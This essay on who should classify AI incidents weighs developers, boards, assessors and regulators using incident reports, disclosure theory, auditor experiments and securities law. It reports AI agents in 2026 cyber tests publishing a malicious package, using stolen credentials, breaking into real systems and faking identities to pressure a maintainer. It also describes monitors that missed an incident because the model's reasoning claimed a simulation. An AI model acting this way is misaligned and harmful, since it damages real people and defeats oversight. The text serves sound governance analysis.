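# Who should decide whether an AI incident is material or catastrophic-relevant

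## What has to be decided after an AI incident, and who could decide it

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, or acts against what its developer or user intended, during testing, internal use or public use. Most are routine: a coding agent deletes the wrong file, or a chatbot promises a refund that doesn't exist. A few give evidence of a dangerous capability or of misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims or uses means that its developer did not intend. Classifying an incident means deciding which kind it is, often within hours and without the full facts. For now, the companies that build the models mostly do this themselves, and they also decide how, when and what to report, as Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script*. The companies that matter most are frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which train the most capable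 general-purpose AI models.

In one of its 2026 incidents, Anthropic was testing its model Claude Mythos 5 on an exercise that required it to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve secret information. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the model published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python code. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

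The incident did fairly little harm, as far as anyone has found. One company lost control of some credentials, and PyPI's own security systems removed the package.

Whether investors would care depends on other facts, such as lawsuits, new regulation and delayed products. Within about a week of Anthropic's disclosure, a US senator had written to Anthropic and OpenAI to demand information about their security, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026). Anthropic had also stopped running cybersecurity tests, which it regards as a critical step in releasing a model.

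What an incident reveals about the model has to be judged separately from the damage it caused. In July, Anthropic judged its incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because the model had apparently believed that everything it attacked was simulated. By September, Anthropic had re-run parts of the episode with clearer signs that the targets were real, and the model had still attacked. The company then called the behaviour misaligned and the incidents serious, although the damage had not changed.

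### Material and catastrophic-relevant

An incident is material if it is important enough that a reasonable investor would want to know about it, which is the test used in US securities law. An incident is catastrophic-relevant if it gives evidence that a model has a capability or tendency that could lead to mass harm, regardless of how much harm the incident itself did. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI indicates which capabilities and tendencies are relevant by naming four high-risk domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber capabilities; large-scale manipulation; and loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) defines loss of control strictly, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

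An incident at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, comes close to being catastrophic-relevant without being material. In July 2026 AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models. AISI's *Incident Report* records that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake identities to press a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, and no revenue or customer data was lost that would concern an investor. But AISI had never before seen risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

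An incident can also be material without being catastrophic-relevant. For example, a listed retailer's AI purchasing agent might misread a discount rule and order excess stock worth a fifth of the year's profit. Shareholders would want to know, but nobody would learn anything new about the harm AI models can do to the world.

The categories overlap. An investor in Anthropic might still have wanted to hear about the AISI incident, if only because regulators would. The overlap probably grows as frontier developers sell shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic's share-sale filing warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But a general warning doesn't classify any particular incident, and this one is written for people deciding whether to buy shares. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO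 filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else.

### The chain of decisions

Classification is one step in handling an AI incident. The steps are noticing the incident, classifying it for the first time, escalating it, telling outsiders, investigating, reclassifying it and acting. The order varies, and not every incident goes through every step.

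Incidents are hard to notice. Anthropic found its first three in late July, although the earliest dated from April. OpenAI's disclosure of a similar incident had prompted it to review 141,006 test runs. The two victims that Anthropic could reach had noticed nothing. The review also missed a fourth incident, from January, which staff discovered in August while assembling records for an outside investigator. Companies can't leave the job to automated monitors either. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

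Whoever is on duty usually makes the first classification. At AISI, security staff saw data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. They declared a security incident and stopped every run within about an hour. On June 27, on-call staff at OpenAI traced an alert to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test did not need to stop. Two weeks later, agents in such tests broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Stopping the test might not have prevented the break-in, since the agents later got out by a different route, but OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

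Escalation means passing an incident to people with more authority, inside or outside the company. Someone must then decide whether and when to tell the victims, the authorities and the public. Anthropic notified the affected organisations three days after identifying the incidents. OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and later apologised for waiting until it had finished its internal investigation. An investigation can take weeks and may lead to reclassification, as it did with Mythos 5.

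Action, the last step, can mean repairing a test environment, retraining a model or delaying a release. It can begin before the other steps are finished. Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests on July 23, the day before it had identified all three incidents, because it had seen signs that something was wrong. After a provisional stop like this, a mistake in the first classification does less harm.

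Without such a stop, the first classification often settles whether anything else happens. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, built a procedure for deciding which incidents need an international response. Its three outcomes are escalate, alert and discard, and it has no step for reviewing discarded incidents. They also found that if nobody holds the relevant data, or nobody has defined the type of harm, even a well-drafted threshold later in the procedure cannot catch the incident.

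This also means that the mistakes outsiders learn about are disproportionately mistakes about incidents that somebody had already taken seriously. Anthropic could reverse its July judgment because it had already published the incidents and was arranging an outside review. But if an engineer marks an incident as routine and closes the file, there is normally nobody to reopen it.

### Four possible deciders

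The developer's staff and executives are the first who could decide. They run the monitors, hold the records and can stop a test. Many frontier developers also publish a safety framework, which sets out how the company assesses and manages severe risks from its models and may specify who makes which judgment.

A company's board of directors can overrule the executives and dismiss the chief executive, but it depends heavily on those executives for information and meets too rarely to handle urgent alerts.

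Independent assessors are outside specialists who examine models or incidents. Some, called embedded assessors, have staff-like access inside an AI company. The most prominent independent assessor is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, a research organisation, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) about the Hugging Face break-in. Outside assessors can still have a stake in an incident. AISI normally assesses other organisations' models, but in July 2026 one of its own tests went wrong, and it asked METR for an independent review.

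Regulators are public bodies with legal powers over developers. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident", and the EU AI Act requires providers to report a "serious incident". Neither statutory category exactly matches "catastrophic-relevant".

The four options can be combined. For example, staff could classify every incident within the hour, an assessor could review their classifications, and a regulator could have the power to overrule both. How well the review works depends largely on which files the assessor sees. An assessor who sees only the incidents that staff escalated can correct false alarms but will never find an incident that staff wrongly dismissed. To find those, the assessor needs to sample the dismissed cases or search the raw records.

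### Five criteria for comparing them

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) say that a government body receiving safety information from developers needs information security, technical competence, independence, and the resources and legal authority to respond. Whoever classifies incidents needs slightly different qualities.

- Access to the facts. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, identify activity logs, documentation of and access to the system, and details of the tools that an agent used. Public incident databases usually lack an agent's chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces as it works. Information security belongs here too, because developers won't hand sensitive records to a body that leaks.
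- Expertise. Reading the log is often not enough. Anthropic's reversal on Mythos 5 rested on re-running the model from chosen points with altered evidence, and on analysing its internal activity.
- Speed. AISI contained its incident in about an hour. METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's incidents runs for an initial eight weeks. Both timescales are reasonable, but for different links in the chain.
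- Independence, in the sense that the decider neither gains nor loses by the answer.
- Accountability for mistakes. Someone must be able to discover that a classification was wrong and make the decider answer for it.

No decider does well on all five criteria. The developer's staff have access to the evidence and can decide quickly, but their employer has the most to lose from a serious classification. An assessor or regulator has less financial stake in the outcome but also less access to the logs. Legal powers or contracts can increase that access. For example, METR's agreement with Anthropic covers records from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information.

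### Missed alarms, false alarms and the hard cases

Whoever decides can treat a serious incident as routine, which is a missed alarm, or a routine incident as serious, which is a false alarm. Any decider who raises the alarm more readily will miss fewer serious incidents but raise more false alarms.

Let *p* be the probability that an incident is serious, *M* the loss from a missed alarm and *F* the loss from a false one. Treating the incident as serious gives the lower expected loss when *pM* exceeds (1 − *p*)*F*, that is, when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If the loss from a missed alarm is 99 times the loss from a false one, the threshold is 1%. But if the company bears the whole loss from a false alarm, in halted tests and late products, and only a tenth of the loss from a missed one, because outsiders suffer the rest, its own threshold rises to about 9%. The numbers are invented,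 but they illustrate how a company and a regulator could agree on every fact, and on the probability, and still classify the same incident differently.

Searching for incidents also produces many false alarms. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. The first pass flagged 9.2 million, too many for any human team to read, so Anthropic had Claude do the second pass. That pass re-identified the four known incidents and found nothing else as severe. Automated reviewers can also miss incidents. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's chain of thought, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

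Near misses, incidents that caused little or no harm but could have caused much more, are especially hard to classify. Sidhu and colleagues note that most policy definitions of an incident, including that of the OECD (the intergovernmental economic organisation), require harm to have occurred. They also found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI, though mature high-risk industries have them. Gomez and colleagues included a near-miss step in their procedure, with mixed results on ten incidents. The step identified an exposed database on a platform for AI agents, which had caused modest harm but could have caused severe harm. However, the procedure discarded an alleged plot to use ricin, which they had included as a near miss involving weapons.

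Incidents during testing raise a further difficulty because the conditions are artificial. Developers and evaluators often switch off safeguards to measure what a model can do, and the model may have good reason to treat the situation as an exercise. AISI urged caution about its own July incident, which involved a small number of events under very specific conditions. There are therefore reasonable grounds for discounting bad behaviour in tests, but a developer with a product to release also has an incentive to discount it.

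The evidence from Mythos 5 weakens that argument. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated AISI's test in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other providers behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of alignment failure even when a model's reasoning refers to a simulation. This will produce some false alarms, because a model is sometimes right that it is in a simulation, but the opposite policy would have people classify a model's actions based on its own account of its situation.

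## Theory and experiments on judges with a stake in the answer

A company that bears only part of the loss from a missed alarm will raise too few alarms, while a regulator's stake can lead it to raise too many. Experiments, mostly on auditors and advisers, give some idea of how people judge when they have a stake in the answer.

### Who bears the harm and who bears the cost

Suppose an incident points to a catastrophe that has probability *p* and would do harm *H*. Escalating the incident costs *C* in halted tests, staff time and late products, whether or not the alarm is justified. If escalation always averts the harm, society as a whole should escalate when *pH* is greater than *C*.

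Suppose, hypothetically, that an incident has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in harm and that escalating it costs $20 million. The expected harm is $100 million, five times the cost, so society should escalate. But a developer might bear only 5% of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, while paying the whole cost of escalating. It then compares $5 million with $20 million and keeps the incident to itself. With these numbers, the developer would have to bear at least 20% of the harm before escalating was in its own interest.

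A regulator can make the opposite mistake and escalate when it should not. Suppose the probability is 0.1%, so that the expected harm is $10 million and society should not spend $20 million to avert it. If the public would blame the regulator for half of the harm, and the regulator bears only a tenth of the cost of escalating, it weighs $5 million of expected harm against $2 million of cost and escalates.

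More generally, a decider who bears a share *h* of the harm and a share *c* of the cost will escalate if *p* is greater than (*c*/*h*) × (*C*/*H*).

| Decider | Share of harm | Share of cost | Escalates if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | 100% | 100% | 0.2% |
| Developer | 5% | 100% | 4% |
| Regulator | 50% | 10% | 0.04% |

Neither the developer nor the regulator is neutral. The developer misses every incident between 0.2% and 4%, and the regulator raises false alarms about every incident between 0.04% and 0.2%. A decider is neutral if the two shares are equal, however small. If both are zero, as they might be for an assessor on a flat fee, the decider has no reason to favour either answer, but also no reason to look hard for the right one.

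Which bias does more damage depends on the mix of incidents. A single false alarm costs society at most $20 million here, while the developer's worst mistake, at just under 4%, has an expected net cost of almost $380 million. But routine incidents are probably far more common than serious ones. If there were a hundred incidents at 0.1% for each incident at 1%, the regulator's false alarms would cost a net $1 billion, compared with $80 million for the developer's one missed alarm.

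The assumption that escalation averts the harm also matters a lot. If escalation worked only one time in ten, escalating the 1% incident would be worth $10 million, and society should not pay $20 million for it. So a developer could in good faith decline to escalate because it thinks the people it would tell can't do much. The model also takes *p* as given, but in practice somebody has to estimate it.

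### Reading a developer's silence

Even if a developer would rather keep quiet, outsiders might learn the truth by treating its silence as bad news. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyses this as a game between a salesman and a buyer, and suggests that a similar game could describe a regulated firm and its regulator. The salesman can report or conceal any data about the product but cannot falsify it. If reporting is free and the buyer can detect that something is missing, the buyer should adopt "extreme skepticism" and assume that whatever the salesman withheld is very unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. Sanford Grossman published a similar argument in the same year.

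Suppose every AI model has a danger level from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and each developer knows its own model's level and can prove it. If every developer kept quiet, outsiders would assume the average, 3, so developers at levels 1 and 2 would gain by disclosing. Once they do, silence implies a level of 3, 4 or 5, with an average of 4, so developers at level 3 gain by disclosing too. Silence then implies an average of 4.5, so developers at level 4 also disclose. Only developers at level 5 stay silent, and outsiders can therefore infer that a silent developer's model is at level 5.

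This fails when outsiders can't tell whether the firm knows anything. Dye (1985) asked in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* why managers are reluctant to release information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without affecting future earnings. One answer is that investors are unsure whether managers have the information, so managers with bad news can stay silent and appear to have no news.

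In the example, suppose that only half of developers have found out their model's danger level and that nobody can prove ignorance. Developers who find a level of 1, 2 or 3 still disclose it. Those who find a 4 or a 5 stay silent, because outsiders can't tell them apart from developers who never found out. Outsiders rationally estimate the average level among silent developers at about 3.4, which is lower than the true level of every developer that is hiding its result. If 90% of developers have found out, the estimate rises to about 4.3, and only those at level 5 still stay silent. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) likewise derives partial disclosure from investors' uncertainty about what managers know.

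AI incidents seem much closer to Dye's case than to Milgrom's. Until Anthropic searched its test records in July 2026, it was silent about its incidents because it did not know about them. An outsider who read that silence as concealment would have been right that there were incidents but wrong that the company was hiding them. Disclosure can also do harm, since a full account of how a model broke into a system could help attackers or embarrass the victim. Even when the theory's conditions hold, people don't behave quite as it predicts. In laboratory versions of the game, players with the best results nearly always disclose them, but players with poorer results often hide them.

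If developers can conceal incidents because outsiders don't know whether they found any, then rules about looking for incidents should help outsiders more than general appeals for openness. A regulator could require developers to keep logs, search them in a specified way and file a report even when they find nothing. A developer that wanted to conceal an incident would then have to lie rather than stay silent, and a lie is easier to punish. But these rules would not address a developer that finds an incident, investigates it and sincerely concludes that it is routine.

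### Judges who believe their own biased answers

Experiments can easily produce sincere misjudgement of this kind. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms five short cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Half read that the company in the case had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor.

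The auditors leaned by eight percentage points even though they had very little reason to lean at all. They had no real client, gained nothing by approving and didn't have to defend their opinions to anybody. The consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", which should have alerted them to the risk of bias. The result is still not very robust. The eight-point difference is statistically significant by the usual test (p = 0.037), but the difference in the auditors' own views of the correct accounting, which went the same way, is not.

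Moore and colleagues then ran two experiments, with 112 paid volunteers each, to find out whether people believe what they say on behalf of their side. Each group of four had a buyer and a seller of a fictional company, and an agent for each. After advising the buyer or the seller, each agent gave a valuation that only the experimenters would see. The agent earned an extra $3 if this valuation came within $3 million of the $14 million figure set by eight professors of accounting and finance.

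Agents for the seller privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and agents for the buyer at $9.8 million. In the other experiment the averages were $16.5 million and $11.3 million. The agents had read the same information and had a reason to be accurate, so they apparently believed their answers.

The agents' pay did not seem to cause their bias. Some received a flat $9, some earned more if the price favoured their side, and some depended on their buyer or seller for future business, but their private valuations did not differ significantly between these schemes. With only 56 agents spread over three schemes and two sides, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, agents on the flat fee leaned towards their side even though they gained nothing by it. This suggests that a developer can't get neutral classifications from its safety staff merely by not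 tying their bonuses to release dates.

The agents knew that their role had affected their valuations, but they underestimated the effect. In the experiment on pay, buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $0.13 million, but their valuations averaged $4.2 million below the professors'. In the experiment with flat fees for everyone, 57% of agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% were. Moore and colleagues suggest that people who have argued for one side find its arguments easier to recall later. If so, even an honest engineer who has spent a month arguing that a model is ready for release is badly placed to judge an incident involving it.

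They also doubt that heavier legal penalties would help, because penalties are distant and uncertain while client pressure is immediate, and because people can't correct for a bias whose size they don't recognise. This part of the argument goes further than the data. Three dollars is a weak incentive, and the experiments don't show how people would judge if a serious mistake could end their careers.

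Colleagues can exert more immediate pressure. In 1997 Bazerman and two co-authors argued that auditors could not psychologically stay objective under existing arrangements. King (2000), in *An experimental investigation of self-serving biases in an auditing trust game*, tested whether ties to other auditors could offset the bias. In each of 44 pairs of students, one acted as a manager and the other as an auditor, though the instructions never mentioned fraud or audits. The manager chose how much of an investor's money to take. The auditor, without seeing this, chose how far to trust the manager. A suspicious audit cost more, but an auditor who trusted a manager who stole risked paying damages. The auditor learned the outcome only at the end.

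In some settings, managers could send nonbinding messages and build a good record in early rounds, when honesty cost them nothing. In some settings, the auditors also formed a group. They worked together on the instructions and knew that the others would learn who had the highest damages.

| Setting | Auditors chose to trust | Auditors chose the most suspicious option | Managers took the most they could |
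|---|---|---|---|
| No messages, no group | 42% | 24% | 46% |
| Messages, no group | 68% | 21% | 62% |
| Group, no messages | 31% | 49% | 34% |
| Messages and group | 48% | 37% | 51% |

Messages and an easily earned good record raised trust from 42% to 68%, and the managers exploited that trust. When the auditors also belonged to a group, trust fell back to 48%, not significantly different from 42%. So the bias isn't inevitable. The evidence is limited, though, because each setting had only eleven pairs and King's main tests treat each pair's many choices as separate observations. King reports that counting each participant once gives the same pattern with weaker significance.

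The group probably worked because auditors lost face when they missed fraud and had to pay high damages. In a product team where people lose face for stopping a test over a false alarm, group ties would presumably make them more likely to miss real problems. The group could also make auditors too suspicious. Without messages, they chose the most suspicious option 49% of the time, although managers took the most they could only 34% of the time.

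### Disclosing the conflict

An easier remedy is to let the conflicted judge decide but disclose the conflict. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosure can make the advice worse. Their experiment, described in Cain's dissertation, had 147 students. Some estimated the value of six jars of coins after seeing each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. Others acted as advisers, who could examine the jars closely and suggest a value.

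The average jar held $18.16. Advisers who earned more when the estimates were accurate suggested $16.48 on average. Advisers who earned more when the estimates were high suggested $20.16 if the estimators didn't know about this incentive, and $24.16 if they did. Disclosure roughly doubled the exaggeration, from $3.68 to $7.68 above the average suggestion of the advisers with no conflict.

According to Cain and colleagues, advisers may exaggerate more because they expect listeners to discount what they say, or because they feel that a warning makes exaggeration fair. Listeners, meanwhile, discount too little. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both mechanisms in further studies.

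One reason is anchoring, in which a number that people have just seen pulls their own estimate towards it, even if they know the number is worthless. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered questions such as the size of the US population after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some also read a warning that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answer up or down. The suggestions strongly affected the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference. Anchoring also affects professionals. An older study found that a house's listing price sways estate agents' appraisals of it.

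An outside reviewer who starts from a developer's verdict that an incident was "routine" is in a similar position. The verdict may still influence the reviewer, even if the reviewer knows that the developer has a stake in the answer.

Other experiments find conditions under which disclosure helps or conflicts do less damage. Robertson, a law professor at the University of Arizona, found that requiring disclosure improved laypeople's decisions when they could also turn to unbiased advisers. When the advice was not biased, disclosure could hurt them, presumably because they discounted good advice. Deck and Tracy ran another coin-jar experiment, reported in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, in which advisers had to worry about their reputations. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make conflicts worse, but may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

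Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, discount many of the favourable results because, they argue, disclosure does best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain has a stake in this question, having co-written the best-known unfavourable results. But the argument seems right for AI incidents, where a biased classification may well be sincere. Robertson's result is also hard to apply to AI incidents, because outsiders can't get an unbiased second opinion unless somebody independent can see the logs.

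### Changing who hires and pays the auditor

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) changed auditors' incentives in a two-year field experiment with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential had had to hire an auditor, who measured their emissions in three seasons each year and sent a report to the regulator. The written rules looked strict. For example, an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for inaccurate reports.

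In practice the system was corrupt. Plants that reported a price paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost roughly 40,000. This implies that auditors often skipped some measurements and made up the results.

The experiment covered 473 plants. For about half of them, Duflo and colleagues changed four things together:

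- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, so the plants paid them nothing.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges, unannounced, to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they tied the auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

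Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. For particulate matter, an air pollutant, auditors reported only 7% of readings as above the limit, while the engineers reported 59%. The auditors tended to report figures just below the limit, which would pass without attracting attention.

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing worse auditors with better ones. The plants responded by cutting their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations.

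Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the most from a truthful report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% when it was less than one and a half times the limit. Accurate classification of AI incidents would probably also change developers' behaviour mainly where somebody acts on the classification.

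The experiment can't separate the effects of the four changes because they were introduced together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Auditors could take the higher fee and carry on as before if nobody checked their work, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in business if auditors weren't assigned at random. There is some separate evidence for the accuracy bonus. The pollution that auditors reported jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the old system, just when the bonus began, although this is a comparison over time and not a randomised one.

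The package also did not end false reporting. Under the new system, 39% of the auditors' particulate readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings. Duflo and colleagues also warn that over more than two years, the people doing the checks might collude with the auditors.

In a similar scheme for AI, someone other than the developer would choose the assessor and set the fee, and a second assessor would repeat a random sample of the classifications. This would be a large change. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired its own auditor, and Anthropic made its own agreement with METR for the review of its 2026 incidents.

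### Can reputation and liability do the job?

Many economists would reply that conflicted judges already have good reasons to be honest. As King notes, courts and regulators can punish an auditor who misreports, and clients and investors can stop trusting one. A developer that hid a dangerous incident would risk the same punishment and loss of trust. In the cost model, liability raises the developer's share of the harm, and if that share were 20%, the developer in the first example would escalate voluntarily.

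Some evidence supports this reply. Deck and Tracy's result on competition fits it, and Duflo and colleagues found signs that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more even in Gujarat's corrupt market. They add that reputation should work better in concentrated markets, where a few large firms have more to lose. This could apply to the market for assessing frontier AI models, which is small.

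But auditors in Gujarat filed inaccurate reports even though they could lose their licences for it. Seeing a firm punished didn't remove the bias Moore and colleagues measured either. The auditors in that experiment had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and several worried that their old firm's fate would reflect badly on them. They were suspicious and rejected the proposed accounting nearly three-quarters of the time, but they still went easier on a company that had hired them. Duflo and colleagues think recent US history, including the financial crisis, shows that even very concentrated markets need regulatory oversight to keep reports reliable.

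Reputation and liability also depend on somebody discovering the mistake, and people rarely discover that an incident was wrongly dismissed if it did no harm. If a catastrophe follows, the harm may exceed everything the company owns, so no court could make it pay in full. Liability is therefore likely to work best for moderate harms that outsiders can trace to a particular incident. Many catastrophic-relevant incidents that did little damage don't fit that description.

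Separating the people who make a judgment from those with a stake in it might help, even within one company. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of a credit-rating agency in which an internal surveillance team rated complex debt more accurately than the business-oriented team did. The study was not an experiment, and the teams may have differed in other ways, but it suggests that a developer could classify incidents somewhat more accurately if the people responsible for the product didn't do the classifying.

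### How far the results carry to one-off AI incidents

Somebody can count the coins in a jar or measure the emissions from a factory chimney, but nobody can check whether an AI incident really had a 0.1% chance of pointing to a catastrophe. If a developer's staff routinely said 0.1% when the true chance was 1%, and nobody acted on the incidents, it would take about 300 incidents to have a 95% chance of seeing even one catastrophe that would expose the error.

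So an AI version of Gujarat's repeat readings would have to compare one judgment with another. A second team could receive the same logs without the first team's conclusion, which would at least avoid anchoring. But there is only weak evidence that this would remove the bias. Moore and colleagues had half of their auditors work out the correct accounting before deciding whether to approve the company's version, and the order made no significant difference, possibly because knowing who had hired them was enough to bias them.

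Unlike most accident investigators, people investigating an AI incident can re-run the model with altered evidence, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. Part of the classification then becomes a measurement that an outsider can repeat and that could be used to award an accuracy bonus. People must still judge how much the behaviour matters.

Another difference is that people who classify AI incidents seldom get feedback on the ones they dismissed. In King's experiment, auditors trusted managers 68% of the time at first, but only 47% of the time after learning what the managers had been doing. Without such feedback, people who classify incidents are more likely to stay biased than an auditor whose client goes bankrupt.

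It also matters whether misclassification is dishonest or sincere. Gujarat's auditors made up readings, and better incentives can clearly reduce that. Moore and colleagues' agents believed their own figures, so a bonus for accuracy might do less for people like them. Random assignment and central payment could still help, because they would keep the assessor from having a side. But an assessor with no personal tie to the developer might still favour it slightly. Agents who never met the person they were advising gave private valuations that were off by an average of $1.4 million in that person's favour, compared with $3.5 million for the other agents, though the difference between the groups was not quite statistically significant.

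The experiments are better evidence about the direction of the bias than about its size. No one can convert their results into a rate of missed alarms at an AI company, because most of the participants were students or paid volunteers with a few dollars at stake, and the one experiment on professional auditors' judgment used hypothetical cases, on which it found a gap of eight percentage points.

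The experiments also cover the four possible deciders unevenly. A developer's staff are in roughly the position of the agents who had to value their own side's company, and an outside assessor is in that of the auditors in Gujarat. None of the experiments used a board, or officials whom the public would blame for a missed alarm, so in this section only the cost model supports the claim that a regulator tends to raise too many alarms. The nearest evidence comes from King's group of auditors, who became too suspicious when their colleagues would learn which of them had paid the most damages. However, they were students with no power to stop anything.

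## What company records show about materiality decisions in securities law

Public companies have decided for decades whether their own bad news is material, with money and careers at stake. As with AI incidents, the people who decide usually lose something by calling the news serious. Records of these decisions can show whether the bias found in experiments also occurs among professionals, although the records rarely include bad news that a company dismissed and nobody else discovered.

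### What a reasonable investor would want to know

The modern test of materiality comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* Another company, National, was acquiring TSC, and TSC's shareholders had to vote on the deal. They were not told about unfavourable information in an investment bank's letter, or about recent purchases of National's shares that suggested manipulation. A court of appeals held that these omissions were material, reasoning that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important.

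The Supreme Court thought almost anything could pass that test, so it instead required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider the fact important in deciding how to vote. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that companies liable for omitting minor facts might bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". The Court wanted to limit unnecessary disclosures and accepted that companies would omit some important facts as a result.

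The test is harder to apply to an event that may never happen. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a company publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks, although it was. People who sold their shares before the merger announcement sued. The company argued that talks became material only once the parties had agreed on price and structure. The Court rejected this cut-off and told judges to weigh both the probability of the event and its magnitude for the company.

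If a merger would raise a company's share price by 50% and has a 20% chance of going ahead, the talks are worth about 10% of the share price, enough that most investors would want to know about them. But the Court gave no such formula and set no minimum, so two honest people can agree on the figures and still disagree about whether the talks are material.

In a later case, Matrixx, which made a cold remedy called Zicam, had received reports that some users lost their sense of smell. It argued that such reports could not be material unless they showed a statistically significant increase in risk. The law firm Proskauer's *Supreme Court Rejects Bright Lines Materiality Test* explains that the Court refused in 2011 to adopt this rule and asked again whether the omitted fact would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information. A small number of reports can be enough to be material,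 which matters for AI developers because they often have only a handful of incidents to go on.

A company doesn't always have to disclose a material fact. The Court said in *Basic* that silence is not misleading unless the company has a duty to speak, and it applied the same principle in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024). A listed company must avoid misleading half-truths and disclose what its regular reports specifically require, but it has no general duty to announce every material fact immediately. The law is stricter about documents used to sell new shares. If such a document omits a material fact that it should have contained, buyers can sue the company without proving that anyone meant to deceive them.

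### Why a percentage is not enough

Accountants long used a simpler rule, which presumed that an error of less than 5% of profit was immaterial. In August 1999 the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, published Staff Accounting Bulletin 99 to stop companies from relying on that rule alone. The staff accepted the 5% threshold as a first step but not as a substitute for a full analysis.

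For example, suppose analysts expect a company to earn $1.00 a share, and it earns 99 cents. A one-cent error is only about 1% of profit, but it hides that the company missed expectations. The bulletin's other examples include errors that turn a loss into a profit, disguise a trend, make the company appear to comply with a loan agreement, conceal an unlawful transaction or increase managers' pay.

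In these examples, an error matters because of what it reveals or conceals, which its size may not indicate. The same is true of AI incidents. A threshold based on the cost of the damage would probably have excluded the malicious software package that Mythos 5 published, since the package did little harm. But without a threshold, the decider has more discretion, which is a disadvantage when the decider has a stake in the answer.

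### Who decides, and in what order

When a company finds an error in its published accounts, its finance staff normally make the first judgment about whether it is material. They calculate the size of the error, work through the bulletin's considerations and write a memo for senior executives. The outside auditor then reviews the analysis. The auditor is legally independent, but the company pays it, and experiments suggest that this alone may affect its judgment.

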